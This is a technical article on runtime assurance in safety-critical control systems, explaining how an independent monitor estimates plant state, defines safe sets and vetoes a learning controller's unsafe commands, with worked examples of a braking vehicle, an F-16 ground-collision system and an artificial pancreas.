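# Independent monitors that veto a learning controller in safety-critical control systems

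## The control loop, the learning controller and the monitor's task

A control system repeatedly measures a physical process and corrects it to keep it on course, as a car's cruise control and an aircraft's autopilot do. Engineers call a system safety-critical when a mistake could kill people or wreck equipment, and regulators usually want evidence that its controller is safe before it goes into service. A learning controller, which gets its behaviour from training, can perform very well, but nobody yet knows how to produce that evidence for the more capable kinds. One answer is to leave the learning controller unproven and add a monitor, a separate component that sits between the controller and the machinery and can reject the controller's commands. Such designs are called runtime assurance because the checking happens while the system runs.

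### The loop and the monitor's place in it

The plant is the physical system under control, such as a car, an aircraft or a reactor. Its state is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs and disturbances, determine how it will behave. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. Sensors measure the plant, the controller computes a control input (or command), and actuators such as brakes, valves or rudders turn the command into a physical effect. Then the sensors measure again. Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* describes the classical version, in which the controller uses the error, the difference between the desired and observed states, to pick the command that will bring the error to zero.

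*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) shows this loop in two diagrams, the second of which adds a box between the controller and the plant. In that diagram, the controller's output is only a proposal, u_des. The box takes u_des and the current state x and sends a command, u_act, to the actuators. Its first priority is to keep the plant within its safety constraints. Subject to that, it keeps u_act close to u_des, and it passes a safe proposal through unchanged.

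Some designs adjust an unsafe command, whereas a monitor with a veto can only pass the command or block it. After a block, a simpler, trusted fallback controller has to act, because a moving plant does not stop just because it receives no command.

The mapping from x and u_des to u_act does not depend on how the controller arrived at its proposal, so the controller can even be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. The system needed the aircraft's state, the ground's position and a recovery manoeuvre that works, but no model of the pilot.

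### Why a learned controller resists verification

Verification means checking that a system meets its requirements. For a classical flight controller, this takes many steps, but each has something definite to check against. Engineers design the controller against a mathematical model of the aircraft and prove that it brings the error smoothly to zero on that model. They add margins for whatever the model leaves out (Rushby lists rivets, dents, paint and the distribution of weight). Then they show that the software implements exactly the algorithm they analysed, and flight tests validate the result.

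A learned controller may lack the written requirements that verification starts from. Engineers often use learning because nobody could write the desired behaviour down as explicit logic. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) make this point in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a report for NASA, and expect some learned aircraft functions to have no conventional requirements at all. If a network steers from camera images, no document lists which pixel patterns call for which steering angle, so a verifier has nothing to compare the network with.

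Researchers can still state a requirement for the whole loop ("the vehicle never hits the wall") and try to prove that the loop meets it with this network inside. They have succeeded with small networks. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) describes the exact methods, which search exhaustively for a counterexample and certify the controller if none exists, and notes that they scale poorly to large state spaces and deeper networks. Bound propagation, which needs less computation, produces a guaranteed overestimate of what the network can output. It scales better, but the overestimate may be too loose to prove anything useful. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, call formal verification "not a practical reality" for deep networks with very many parameters. The networks now entering vehicles and drones are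 even harder to verify. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, report severe problems of both scale and specification in applying formal proof directly to foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind chatbots and, increasingly, robots.

When engineers can't prove a property of ordinary software, they can at least read the code to see why it should hold, but they can't do this with the weights of a trained network. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, want engineers to treat learned components as untrusted black boxes and to check or guard them from outside.

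Retraining makes these problems worse, because a proof about one set of weights may not hold for the next. The extreme case is a controller that continues to adjust itself in flight. Such adaptive control has a bad history in aviation, and Rushby attributes the crash of an X-15 rocket plane and the death of its pilot to it. He lists three obstacles to certifying these controllers. Two components share the control task and can interfere with each other; engineers cannot prove stability against a model that the system learns only at run time; and aviation's software guidelines assume a deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm, which an adaptive controller is not. He thinks advanced control theory could overcome the first two obstacles but offers no such remedy for the third.

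That leaves testing, and here the obstacle is arithmetic. Civil aviation rules require that a combination of failures with catastrophic consequences be "extremely improbable", which engineers translate as a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, one in a billion. Suppose that failures arrive at a constant rate λ. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁹, a tester needs e^(−λT) to fall to 0.05, which takes

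T ≈ 3/λ = 3 × 10⁹ hours

without one failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years. The electrically controlled Airbus family had logged more than 40 million flight hours when Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, described its design. Even a spotless record of that length would support a bound of only about 7.5 × 10⁻⁸, some 75 times too weak. Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, showed in 1993 that testing alone cannot establish rates this low, as Winther and Fredriksen recall. With a learning controller there is the further trouble that each retraining arguably sets the clock back to zero.

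Alves and colleagues write the rate of undetected danger as F × P, where F is the rate at which the aircraft (automation and pilot together) gets into a dangerous condition and P is the probability that the monitor misses it. They propose P ≤ 0.1, a figure they admit is arbitrary. A monitor that meets this limit cuts the rate of undetected danger by a factor of ten, which is enough for an aircraft that is already close to the target. It is far too little for a learner that has, say, 300,000 hours without a dangerous condition behind it. That record supports a rate of about 10⁻⁵ per hour, so to reach the target the monitor would have to miss no more than one danger in 10,000. P also has to be the miss rate for the dangers that this particular controller produces, and a fault that misleads both the controller and the monitor can push it towards 1.

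So the scheme is worthwhile only if engineers can verify the monitor far more thoroughly than the controller. Hobbs and colleagues give reasons to expect this: the monitor has safety constraints but no performance goals, its verification does not become harder as the controller grows more complex, and nobody has to repeat that verification when the controller changes. They add that runtime assurance is no substitute for having some confidence in the controller. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) treats it as an open question whether anyone can define a monitor and a backup that are simpler to verify than the learned component. This is surely possible for a chemical tank with a level gauge, but much less clear for a car in traffic, where the monitor has to perceive other road users. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a guard may then need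 AI of its own.

### Four functions

Collins Aerospace classifies runtime monitors by what they watch. Some check whether the learned component's inputs fall in regions where it performs badly, and others watch its internal activations. A third kind checks its outputs against fixed bounds. A fourth watches the system rather than the component, for instance the system's position relative to a runway or a geofence. The full monitor considered here watches the plant and the commands together, and has four functions.

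The monitor estimates the current state of the plant, because the same command can be harmless in one state and fatal in another. It also estimates the desired state set by the operator, as a reference for judging where the plant is heading. It infers the controller's intent from the control inputs, so that it can detect a drift towards the wrong target before any single command is dangerous. Finally, it vetoes any command that would take the plant out of the approved envelope, the set of states in which the plant is permitted to be. Without the veto, it could only raise an alarm.

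Here, "intent" means the target or plan that best explains a run of commands, and implies no mental state. Someone who logs when a heater switches on and off can infer the thermostat's intent, which is to hold the room at 20 degrees. The householder may have wanted 18 degrees, so the controller's target has to be distinguished from the state its user wants.

A monitor that vetoes commands according to their outcome can hardly do without the first and last of the four. The middle two are optional, and some engineers would leave them out on principle. Alves and colleagues hold that a monitor should ensure the safety of the aircraft as a whole and should not second-guess the automation. This is reasonable, because an aircraft can fly safely to the wrong airport, and a monitor that infers intent can get it wrong and block good commands. But inferring intent can also give everyone more time to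 react. A check on the state alone may intervene only at the last moment when the fallback still works, while a monitor that infers intent may identify a wrong target earlier.

### Where the parts come from

The oldest of these parts is the paired computer. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Traverse and colleagues explain that each Airbus flight control computer pairs a command channel, which performs the computer's task, with a monitoring channel, which checks it. The two channels have separate processors, power supplies and software. If their results diverge significantly, relays cut the computer off from the outside and a standby takes over. Concorde's autopilot computers already had this arrangement, and the A320 brought it into airline service in 1988 as part of a fully electrical system.

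This is a true veto by a separate component, but the two channels can check each other because engineers have specified the right answer, and a learned controller has no such specification. Without one, disagreement between two computations shows that something is wrong but not which computation is at fault, and agreement shows even less. A monitor for a learning controller therefore has to apply a weaker test, checking whether a command is survivable rather than whether it is the best one.

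Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems, already had an arrangement suited to that question, the "safety bag". Winther and Fredriksen use the term for any architecture that keeps an AI failure from putting the system into a hazardous state. They compare it with the trip systems that shut down nuclear reactors and with railway signals that fall back to "stop". If the plant already has such an independent protective layer, they argue, a learning controller is mainly a reliability problem, because its mistakes cause shutdowns rather than accidents. If it has none, three claims need support: that the monitor detects trouble and hands over control before the plant becomes unsafe, that the older control logic can avoid the unsafe state from there, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make that logic fail. Winther had set out these claims specifically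 for AI in 2006. The safety bag does not depend on what is inside the controller, so the controller can keep learning in service.

Simplex, which Lui Sha developed in the 1990s, gave control engineers a mathematical version of the independent monitor. An untrusted controller operates inside a boundary, and a certified one takes over when the plant reaches it. Rushby compares the boundary to a guardrail. The design attracted him because the certified controllers can be crude, since they have to be safe but don't have to perform well.

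In *Stable adaptive control with online learning*, Kim and Ng (2004) used a monitor to veto whole controllers rather than single commands. The monitor examined the controllers that the learning algorithm suggested during operation and rejected those that would lead to instability. Kim and Ng took this approach instead of proving in advance that a learning method would be stable.

The "pervasive monitoring" that Alves and colleagues proposed in 2018 is closer in breadth to the full design. It would compare the state of the entire aircraft, and the inferred state of its surroundings, with models of safe flight built from regulations and flying manuals. This covers the first function thoroughly and includes a detailed version of the approved envelope, but it leaves out the inference of intent.

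No known text combines all four functions. The complete monitor is assembled from parts that different groups built for different purposes, and evidence that one part works is not evidence that the whole does. The newest work stays close to the older pattern. For vehicles and robots that run on foundation models, Zheng and colleagues still place a Simplex layer at the bottom of their design, with a verified controller as a backup.

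### A vehicle and a wall

A small example can illustrate all four functions. A vehicle drives in a straight line towards a wall at 18 m/s, about 65 km/h. Its brakes can decelerate it at 6 m/s² at most. The learning controller issues a command every 0.1 s, and the monitor passes or vetoes it. The vehicle travels up to 1.8 m between decisions.

The state has two parts, the distance d to the wall and the speed v towards it. The command is an acceleration a, which is negative for braking and cannot go below −6. While the vehicle is moving, one step of the loop changes the state as follows:

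new distance = d − 0.1v − 0.005a

new speed = v + 0.1a

The approved envelope requires only that d stay above zero, but a car can be inside it and still be unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues, who also use the example of a car and a wall, describe a car two feet from the wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall yet, but it cannot stop in time.

The operator's desired state is a standstill at a marked line some way short of the wall. Training determines the controller's own target, which may be the same line, a point a little beyond it, or a point behind the wall. The monitor has no access to that target. It receives the operator's setting, noisy measurements of d and v, and a stream of values of a, and it has a tenth of a second to check each value of a.

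## The approved envelope: which states and commands are safe

To veto commands, a monitor needs a rule that separates safe ones from dangerous ones. The rule has to account for the states the plant can still reach as well as its current state, because a vehicle inside the approved envelope may already be unable to stop in time.

### Permitted states and safe states

Hobbs and colleagues start from a list of M limits. They write each one as a function φᵢ of the state x that is zero or positive as long as the plant respects that limit. The constraint set C_A contains the states that respect all the limits at once:

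C_A = { x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, M }

This is the approved envelope in mathematical form. The vehicle has only one limit, φ(x) = d. (Strictly, the ≥ sign also permits a vehicle at rest with its bumper against the wall. A designer who dislikes that can measure d from a line a metre short of the wall.)

A safe set C_S is a part of C_A that the plant never leaves once it is inside, under some control law that the actuators can actually carry out:

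if x(t₀) is in C_S, then x(t) is in C_S for all t ≥ t₀

A safe set contains only states within the plant's limits, and it is forward invariant, meaning that a plant that starts in the set stays in it. One plant has many safe sets because each depends on the control law. A vehicle has a smaller safe set if it always brakes gently than if it brakes hard. The viability kernel is the largest safe set that any available control law can achieve. From a state outside it, no sequence of commands keeps the plant within its limits.

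For the vehicle, the kernel follows from the formula for stopping distance. A vehicle with speed v and maximum deceleration b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so while it is moving towards the wall the kernel consists of the states with

d ≥ v²/(2b)

With a braking deceleration of b = 6 m/s², the vehicle needs 27 m to stop from 18 m/s. At 12 m from the wall the highest safe speed is 12 m/s, and at 3 m it is 6 m/s.

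If the vehicle brakes fully from 18 m/s when it is 26 m from the wall, it hits the wall 2.4 seconds later at about 3.5 m/s. Until then it is in a permitted state, even though it can no longer avoid the collision.

Designers can sometimes choose limits that the system can keep obeying from every permitted state. In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) impose a speed limit that falls as one spacecraft approaches another. They calculate that the thrusters are strong enough to keep obeying the limit from any state that satisfies it, so the constraint set is itself a safe set. The same approach would work for the vehicle if the envelope capped its speed at √(2bd) instead of only forbidding a collision.

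### The one-step test

A command is admissible if the state it leads to is still in the safe set C_S. Let F(x, u) be the state the plant reaches one step after receiving command u in state x. The monitor computes F(x, u_des) for the controller's proposal u_des, passes the proposal if the result is in C_S, and otherwise vetoes it.

In a step of T seconds with acceleration a, the vehicle covers vT + aT²/2 metres and ends at speed v + aT. From there it needs another (v + aT)²/(2b) metres to stop. Both distances have to fit in front of the wall:

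vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) ≤ d

At 18 m/s, with T = 0.1 s and b = 6 m/s², the left-hand side comes out as follows.

| Proposed acceleration (m/s²) | Speed after the step (m/s) | Distance covered in the step (m) | Stopping distance afterwards (m) | Total needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 18.2 | 1.81 | 27.60 | 29.41 |
| 0 | 18.0 | 1.80 | 27.00 | 28.80 |
| −2 | 17.8 | 1.79 | 26.40 | 28.19 |
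| −6 | 17.4 | 1.77 | 25.23 | 27.00 |

At 30 m from the wall, the monitor passes an acceleration of 2 m/s² with 59 cm to spare. At 29 m it vetoes that command but still passes a steady speed. At 28 m it passes only braking of about 2.65 m/s² or more, and at 27 m only full braking. Any closer than that, it vetoes every command, so the test has to begin while the vehicle is still in the safe set.

If the vehicle starts in the safe set, induction shows that it never hits the wall. Suppose that v²/(2b) ≤ d holds now. If the proposal passes the test, the inequality also holds after the step, because that is what the test checks. If the proposal fails, the monitor replaces it with full braking. Setting a = −b in the formula reduces the left-hand side to v²/(2b), which is at most d by assumption. Either way, the vehicle starts the next step in the safe set, and the argument repeats.

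*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same inequality for a train that has to stop before the end of its assigned stretch of track. The paper states it in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for software that controls physical motion, so that engineers can construct the induction in a proof assistant. The model allows *at most* T seconds between decisions, which makes the monitor's deadline part of the safety case. The proof still holds if the monitor responds early, but not if it responds late. If the vehicle holds the 2 m/s² command for 0.2 s because the computer missed a cycle, it needs 31.85 m to stop, and the command that the monitor approved with 30 m available leads to a crash.

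### Explicit and implicit safe sets

The vehicle is an unusually easy case because its safe set can be written in one line of algebra. An explicit safe set is one that engineers work out beforehand, as a formula or a table, so the monitor only has to look it up. Most plants have no such formula. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a paper on flight control for the VISTA F-16 jet, attributes the difficulty to actuator limits. Engineers have systematic methods for constructing these sets when control is unlimited, but bounded control makes this hard.

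The most general method is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Engineers divide the state space into a grid and give each point a value, initially its distance from violating a limit. They then step backwards through time, lowering a point's value whenever even the best available command, under the worst disturbance in the model, leads to a state with a lower value. The points whose values remain positive are safe over the period the calculation covers. As that period grows, the set of safe points approaches the viability kernel, provided the hazards don't move.

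The grid becomes too large as the number of state variables grows. With 51 points along each axis, it has 2,601 points for a plant with two state variables and 6.8 million for one with four. A drone whose state includes position, orientation and the rates of both has twelve variables and would need about 3 × 10²⁰ points. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) puts the practical limit at about six state variables.

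Below that limit, the calculation has become much faster. It used to take minutes to hours per problem, so engineers did it once, before the mission. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, recompute the whole set while the robot moves, using a single workstation graphics card. They do this 112 times a second for a standard three-dimensional pursuit problem and 61 times a second for a four-dimensional one. The four-dimensional figure depends on a coarse grid of 31 points per axis. With 51 points, one solution takes 0.22 s, which is too slow for the vehicle's ten decisions a second. Weekly and Bayen say that the exponential growth remains and that they "only move the constants". The speed still matters because a set computed for a dry road does not guarantee safety on a wet one. A robot that maps its surroundings as it moves needs the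 speed even more because, strictly speaking, it requires a new solution after every observation (*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, 2026).

An implicit safe set needs no grid because the monitor never computes the full set. It uses simulation to check whether the fallback controller could rescue the plant from the one state that the proposed command leads to. The command passes if every simulated state lies in C_A and the last one lies in a backup set, a small region where engineers already know that the plant can stay indefinitely. A few seconds of simulation can therefore give a guarantee without a time limit. For the vehicle at 30 m with a proposed acceleration of 2 m/s², the simulation starts from the next state (28.19 m, 18.2 m/s), applies full braking for 31 steps and ends at rest 59 cm from the wall. A standstill serves as the backup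 set for a car. Hobbs and colleagues mention circling patterns for aeroplanes and parking orbits for spacecraft.

Implicit tests need more computing time at each step. In the docking simulations, Dunlap and colleagues found that an implicit test took 11.31 times as much computing time as an explicit one with the same kind of switch, even though they simulated only five seconds ahead. They recommend explicit sets wherever engineers can define them. However, the time needed to simulate one trajectory grows slowly with the number of state variables. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran an implicit test on a highway-driving model with eight state variables, far too many for a fine grid. The test took an average of 2.6 ms of the 50 ms available.

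Both kinds of set tend to be smaller than the kernel, so they cause unnecessary vetoes. An explicit formula for a complicated plant often covers only part of the kernel, because engineers have to choose a shape whose properties they can prove. An implicit set leaves out every state from which the chosen fallback cannot keep the system safe. If the vehicle's fallback braked at only 3 m/s², the boundary at 18 m/s would move from 27 m to 54 m. A larger backup set, which engineers can compute in advance, helps reduce these vetoes. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) starts from a small backup set and enlarges it for this reason.

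In the highway simulation, the one-step test vetoed the main controller even though the car's own lane was clear. The fallback was to move to an empty lane farther over, and another vehicle was in the lane between. The test judged the car by that lane change, which it did not need to make, and left the main controller in charge only 67.5 per cent of the time. A variant called gatekeeper also checks whether the fallback would work if the car carried on for a while first, and it left the main controller in charge throughout. However, gatekeeper has to forecast the main controller's behaviour, here for up to six seconds, which is difficult if that controller is a network whose behaviour nobody can predict well.

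Engineers can also train a model to find the boundary. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a six-rotor drone that must stay inside a geofence. Its fallback is to cut the motors and open a parachute. In simulation, the switch lost one point if the drone left the fence and α points if it deployed the parachute, so a larger α means fewer parachutes and more risk. They restricted the switch to a linear function of a few quantities, such as velocity, wind and the nearest stretch of fence, so engineers could inspect it. Neural networks can represent far more complicated boundaries. Feng and Sahin (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, apply one to a racing car with more than 16,000 sensor inputs. But a learned boundary lacks the induction that protects the vehicle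 at the wall, and a large network inside the monitor brings back the verification problem the monitor was supposed to avoid.

### Who approves an envelope

Where a plant needs certification, the certifying authority gives final approval to its envelope, but people closer to the plant usually supply the numbers. According to Hobbs and colleagues, for example, the developers of the F-16's ground-collision system ranked their requirements as "do no harm", then "do not interfere", then "prevent collisions". They found this order critical to getting the system accepted.

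Pilots helped to decide where the boundary should lie. In a 1995 study they flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and began to pull up when they felt they had to. From their reactions the developers derived the criterion that an intervention does not count as a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before recovery becomes impossible. The boundary therefore reflects what pilots will tolerate as well as what the aircraft can do. This is defensible, since one pilot predicted that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. Pilots can also choose a mode with thinner margins for low flying, so they approve part of the envelope themselves when they fly.

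### How an envelope can be wrong

The induction proves that, if the envelope and the plant model are correct, the vehicle never hits the wall, but it cannot prove that either is correct.

The list of limits may leave out a hazard. The vehicle's envelope accounts only for a wall, so full braking always counts as safe, even with a lorry close behind. Hobbs and colleagues concede that engineers can rarely write down the complete constraint set for a real system. Splitting the work among several monitors, each with its own envelope, creates a different kind of gap. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and cross a geofence. A system that deals with the most critical danger first will save the aircraft but may let it cross the geofence.

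The model of the plant may also be wrong. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes can manage only 4 m/s², while the monitor's model still uses 6. The monitor then lets the vehicle come within 27 m of the wall at 18 m/s, and full braking from there ends in a collision at more than 10 m/s, even though every command passed the monitor's test. Even a 5 per cent descent raises the true stopping distance from 27 m to 29.4 m.

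A monitor can assume the worst brakes and the steepest slope, but it will then veto many commands needlessly. Feng and colleagues start from such cautious bounds and tighten them during operation. In one version of their train model, the actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the command and θ and φ are unknown. The monitor relies only on the braking that the current bounds guarantee, and those bounds gradually narrow as noisy measurements of the train's acceleration accumulate. The guarantee is probabilistic because a run of misleading measurements can produce a false bound. It also depends on the assumed form of the model. If the brakes fade as they heat up, for example, θ is not constant and the proof no longer applies.

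Finally, the right limit can depend on the situation. The F-16's system is designed to prevent descents towards the ground, but a pilot has to descend to land. The requirements therefore forbid automatic recovery during landing, and also during aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could cause an accident. Engineers can handle this by including the phase of flight in the state, as long as they have identified every phase that matters.

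### The same dose, safe and unsafe

In an artificial pancreas, whether a command is safe depends largely on context. The device is an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes, with a controller that reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the dose, typically every five minutes. Too much insulin lowers glucose and can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death, while too little lets glucose rise, which damages tissue. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) presents a monitor that checks the controller's commands against the glucose level, the "insulin on board" (insulin from earlier doses that is still active) and the rate at which each is changing.

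An upper or lower limit on the dose could not express when it is safe to leave the dose unchanged. The monitor treats that command as unsafe if glucose is above target and rising while insulin on board is low and not increasing, because the patient needs more insulin. It also treats the command as unsafe if glucose is below target and falling while insulin on board is high and not decreasing, because the patient needs less. In many other situations the command is fine.

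To define the envelope, clinicians help name the accidents and hazards, and an analyst chooses the quantities to track and lists the dangerous combinations. The thresholds, such as how much insulin on board counts as "little", then come from data. Zhou and colleagues injected faults into the controller's software in simulation and fitted the thresholds to the runs that ended in a hazard.

They compared the result with a monitor based on general medical guidelines, which require glucose to stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL and not to change too fast. On one patient simulator, the guideline monitor missed 32 per cent of the hazards. On another it missed none but raised false alarms on 99 per cent of the safe readings. The context-aware monitor missed at most 2 per cent of hazards on either simulator and raised false alarms on about 1 per cent of safe readings or fewer. Its false-alarm rate was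 higher when measured over whole twelve-hour runs, at 10 to 12 per cent. The thresholds also had to fit the individual. For three patients whose results they report separately, thresholds fitted to other people missed 21 to 28 per cent of hazards, compared with 2 per cent or fewer for personal ones.

These results came from simulations that used virtual patients who neither ate nor exercised and assumed accurate glucose readings. Even under these conditions, the monitor predicted hazards well, about two hours ahead on average, but prevented only 54 per cent of them when Zhou and colleagues let it correct the dose. Its crude correction rule either stopped the insulin or gave the maximum, and false alarms led it to cause eight new hazards. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the device having only an insulin pump, which can add insulin but cannot remove it. Like the vehicle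 26 m from the wall, a patient with normal glucose and far too much insulin on board may already be unable to avoid a hazard, unless someone gives them sugar.

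## Estimating the current state when measurements are uncertain

The one-step test at the wall assumed that the vehicle's distance and speed were known exactly. A real monitor has only sensor readings, which are noisy and often incomplete. For example, no sensor in an artificial pancreas measures insulin on board, so the monitor has to calculate it from past doses and a model of how fast the body uses up insulin.

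The learning controller's network may contain an estimate of the state, but the monitor should not use it. If the controller wrongly estimates that the wall is 60 m away, its commands will be wrong, and a monitor that used the same estimate would approve them.

### How an observer works

An observer is an algorithm that estimates the state by combining a model of the plant with measurements. At each step it uses the model and the last command to predict the next state. It then corrects the prediction by a fraction of the difference between what the sensors measured and what they should have measured:

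new estimate = prediction + L × (measurement − predicted measurement)

Suppose the estimated speed is 18.0 m/s and the command is to accelerate at 2 m/s². The model predicts 18.2 m/s a tenth of a second later, but the speed sensor reads 18.6. With a gain L of 0.5, the new estimate is 18.4. A higher gain corrects errors in the model faster but lets more sensor noise into the estimate.

An observer can also estimate quantities that no sensor measures, as long as they affect something that a sensor measures. For example, it can estimate the vehicle's speed from a series of distance readings. Control engineers call a plant observable if the measurements and commands over some period determine its state completely.

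A monitor only has to estimate the functions of the state that its safety test uses, as Mousavi, Mestres and Ames (2026) point out in *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions*. For example, if the test uses a vehicle's distance to a wall and radar measures that distance, the monitor doesn't need the vehicle's position on a map. The formal condition is functional observability, which requires that any two initial states that produce the same measurements under the same commands also produce the same values of the quantity in the test.

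Mousavi and colleagues also show that the monitor needs to bound only how much it overestimates the safety margin. An overestimate can let a dangerous command through, whereas an underestimate causes unnecessary vetoes. Their proofs cover linear plants with noise-free sensors, where the only uncertainty is the starting state.

### Guaranteed bounds from an interval observer

An ordinary observer gives one value for each quantity, which is almost always slightly wrong. An interval observer instead gives a lower and an upper bound, and the true value is guaranteed to lie between them if sensor errors and disturbances stay within known limits.

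Lan (2023), in *Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems*, constructs one for plants that a computer samples at regular steps. The method is easiest to follow for a single quantity, such as the vehicle's speed v. Let w be the effect of wind and slope over one step, at most 0.05 m/s either way, and let n be the error of the speed sensor, at most 0.3 m/s either way. The plant and the sensor reading y then obey

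new speed = v + 0.1a + w

y = v + n

Since v equals y − n, a share L of v in the first equation can be replaced by the same share of y − n:

new speed = (1 − L)v + L(y − n) + 0.1a + w

The monitor knows y and a but not v, n or w. For the upper bound, it gives each unknown the value that makes the result as large as possible. For the lower bound, it does the opposite:

new upper bound = (1 − L) × upper bound + L(y + 0.3) + 0.1a + 0.05

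new lower bound = (1 − L) × lower bound + L(y − 0.3) + 0.1a − 0.05

To see that the upper bound holds, subtract the true new speed from it. The difference is

(1 − L)(upper bound − v) + L(0.3 + n) + (0.05 − w)

If L is between 0 and 1 and the old bound was valid, none of the three terms can be negative, so the new bound is valid too. The same argument works for the lower bound, so by induction both bounds remain valid at every later step.

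The width of the interval follows its own equation:

new width = (1 − L) × width + 0.6L + 0.1

Suppose the monitor's initial bounds on the speed are 16 and 20 m/s. With L = 0.5, the width falls from 4 m/s to 2.4, 1.6 and 1.2 in the first three steps and settles at 0.8. Setting L = 1 would reduce it to 0.7, the narrowest this formula allows, by using only the latest reading. The monitor can keep the width at 0.6 or less by also discarding any speed that is inconsistent with the newest reading. If the sensor fails, the monitor can set L to zero and use the model alone. The bounds remain valid, but the width grows by 0.1 m/s at every step.

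With several state variables, a matrix replaces the factor 1 − L. None of its entries may be negative, or the bounds could cross. Repeated multiplication by the matrix must also shrink the interval, or the bounds can be correct but too wide to be useful. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) warn in *Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks* that the error can grow without limit if this second condition isn't met. Lan finds a suitable gain by solving an optimisation problem in advance.

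Sometimes no gain meets both conditions. If the vehicle had only a position sensor, the speed's own entry in the matrix would stay at 1 whatever the gain, so the speed interval could never shrink. Engineers would first have to describe the state with different variables. Lan's simulations avoid this problem because their sensors measure every state variable.

One of these simulations resembles the example of the vehicle and the wall. A car whose cruise controller is a small neural network follows another car, and the monitor predicts a lower bound on the gap between them one step ahead. When this bound falls to 5 m, the car brakes at 3 m/s². The monitor raised alerts at about 21, 66 and 69 seconds and prevented a collision that occurred without it. However, the simulated sensors were extremely accurate, with position errors of at most a millimetre.

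The same bounds can reveal a faulty sensor when a reading falls outside its predicted interval. Lan added constant errors to the data about the car in front. The check caught position errors of 5 cm and more and speed errors of 0.12 and 0.2 m/s, but missed a speed error of 0.09 m/s. It also missed every acceleration error, including one of 3 m/s², because the predicted interval covered every acceleration the car was capable of.

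All this assumes that engineers know the plant model and the limits on its disturbances. *Distributed Adaptive Neural Interval Observers for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2026) relaxes the first assumption by representing an unknown part of the plant with two adaptive neural models. But the design relies on the state staying within a prescribed region, normally with the help of a stabilising controller. Engineers cannot assume this when the monitor is there to guard against an untrusted controller.

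### Statistical confidence regions

Many sensors have no firm limit on their error, although large errors are rare. Engineers usually handle this with a Kalman filter, an observer that calculates its gain from the assumed statistics of the noise. Along with the estimate, it produces a covariance matrix, which describes how large the errors in the estimate are likely to be and how they are related. From these, the monitor can construct a confidence region that contains the true state with, say, 95 per cent probability.

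Such a region is often smaller than a guaranteed interval because it leaves out unlikely combinations of errors. But it is easy to overstate the probability that it contains the true state. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, give the example of a plant with 13 state variables and a separate 95 per cent interval for each. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 13 intervals contain the true values is 0.95¹³, or about 51 per cent.

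The chance of error also grows over time. If a monitor makes ten decisions a second using 95 per cent regions, the region will exclude the true state for about one decision in twenty, or once every two seconds on average. To cover a whole journey, engineers can add up the risks of all the steps, but the total soon becomes too large to be useful. They can instead use a confidence sequence, which is a series of regions constructed so that a single error probability covers all the steps together.

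Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, simulated a drone flying past an obstacle, with a safety filter that overrode the controller near the boundary of the unsafe set. When the filter treated noisy position estimates as exact, the drone crashed in 70.8 per cent of 2,000 runs, because the drone could already be past the boundary by the time its estimated position reached it.

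A fixed safety margin helps, but the error changes as the drone moves and new measurements arrive. Paudel and Borquez therefore added the covariance to the state and recalculated the unsafe set, treating the unexpected part of each future measurement as a bounded disturbance that pushes the estimate in the worst direction. They also enlarged the obstacle by κ standard deviations of the position error. The probability that the drone is clear of the obstacle at any one moment is then at least 98.9 per cent with κ = 3 and at least 86.5 per cent with κ = 2. They do not prove a bound for the whole flight.

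| How the filter handles uncertainty | Collisions, κ = 2 | Collisions, κ = 3 | Mean closest clearance, κ = 3 (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the estimate as exact | 70.8% | 70.8% | −0.08 (inside the obstacle) |
| Fixed margin for typical uncertainty | 4.2% | 0.2% | 0.43 |
| Fixed margin for the largest uncertainty | 0% | 0% | 0.79 |
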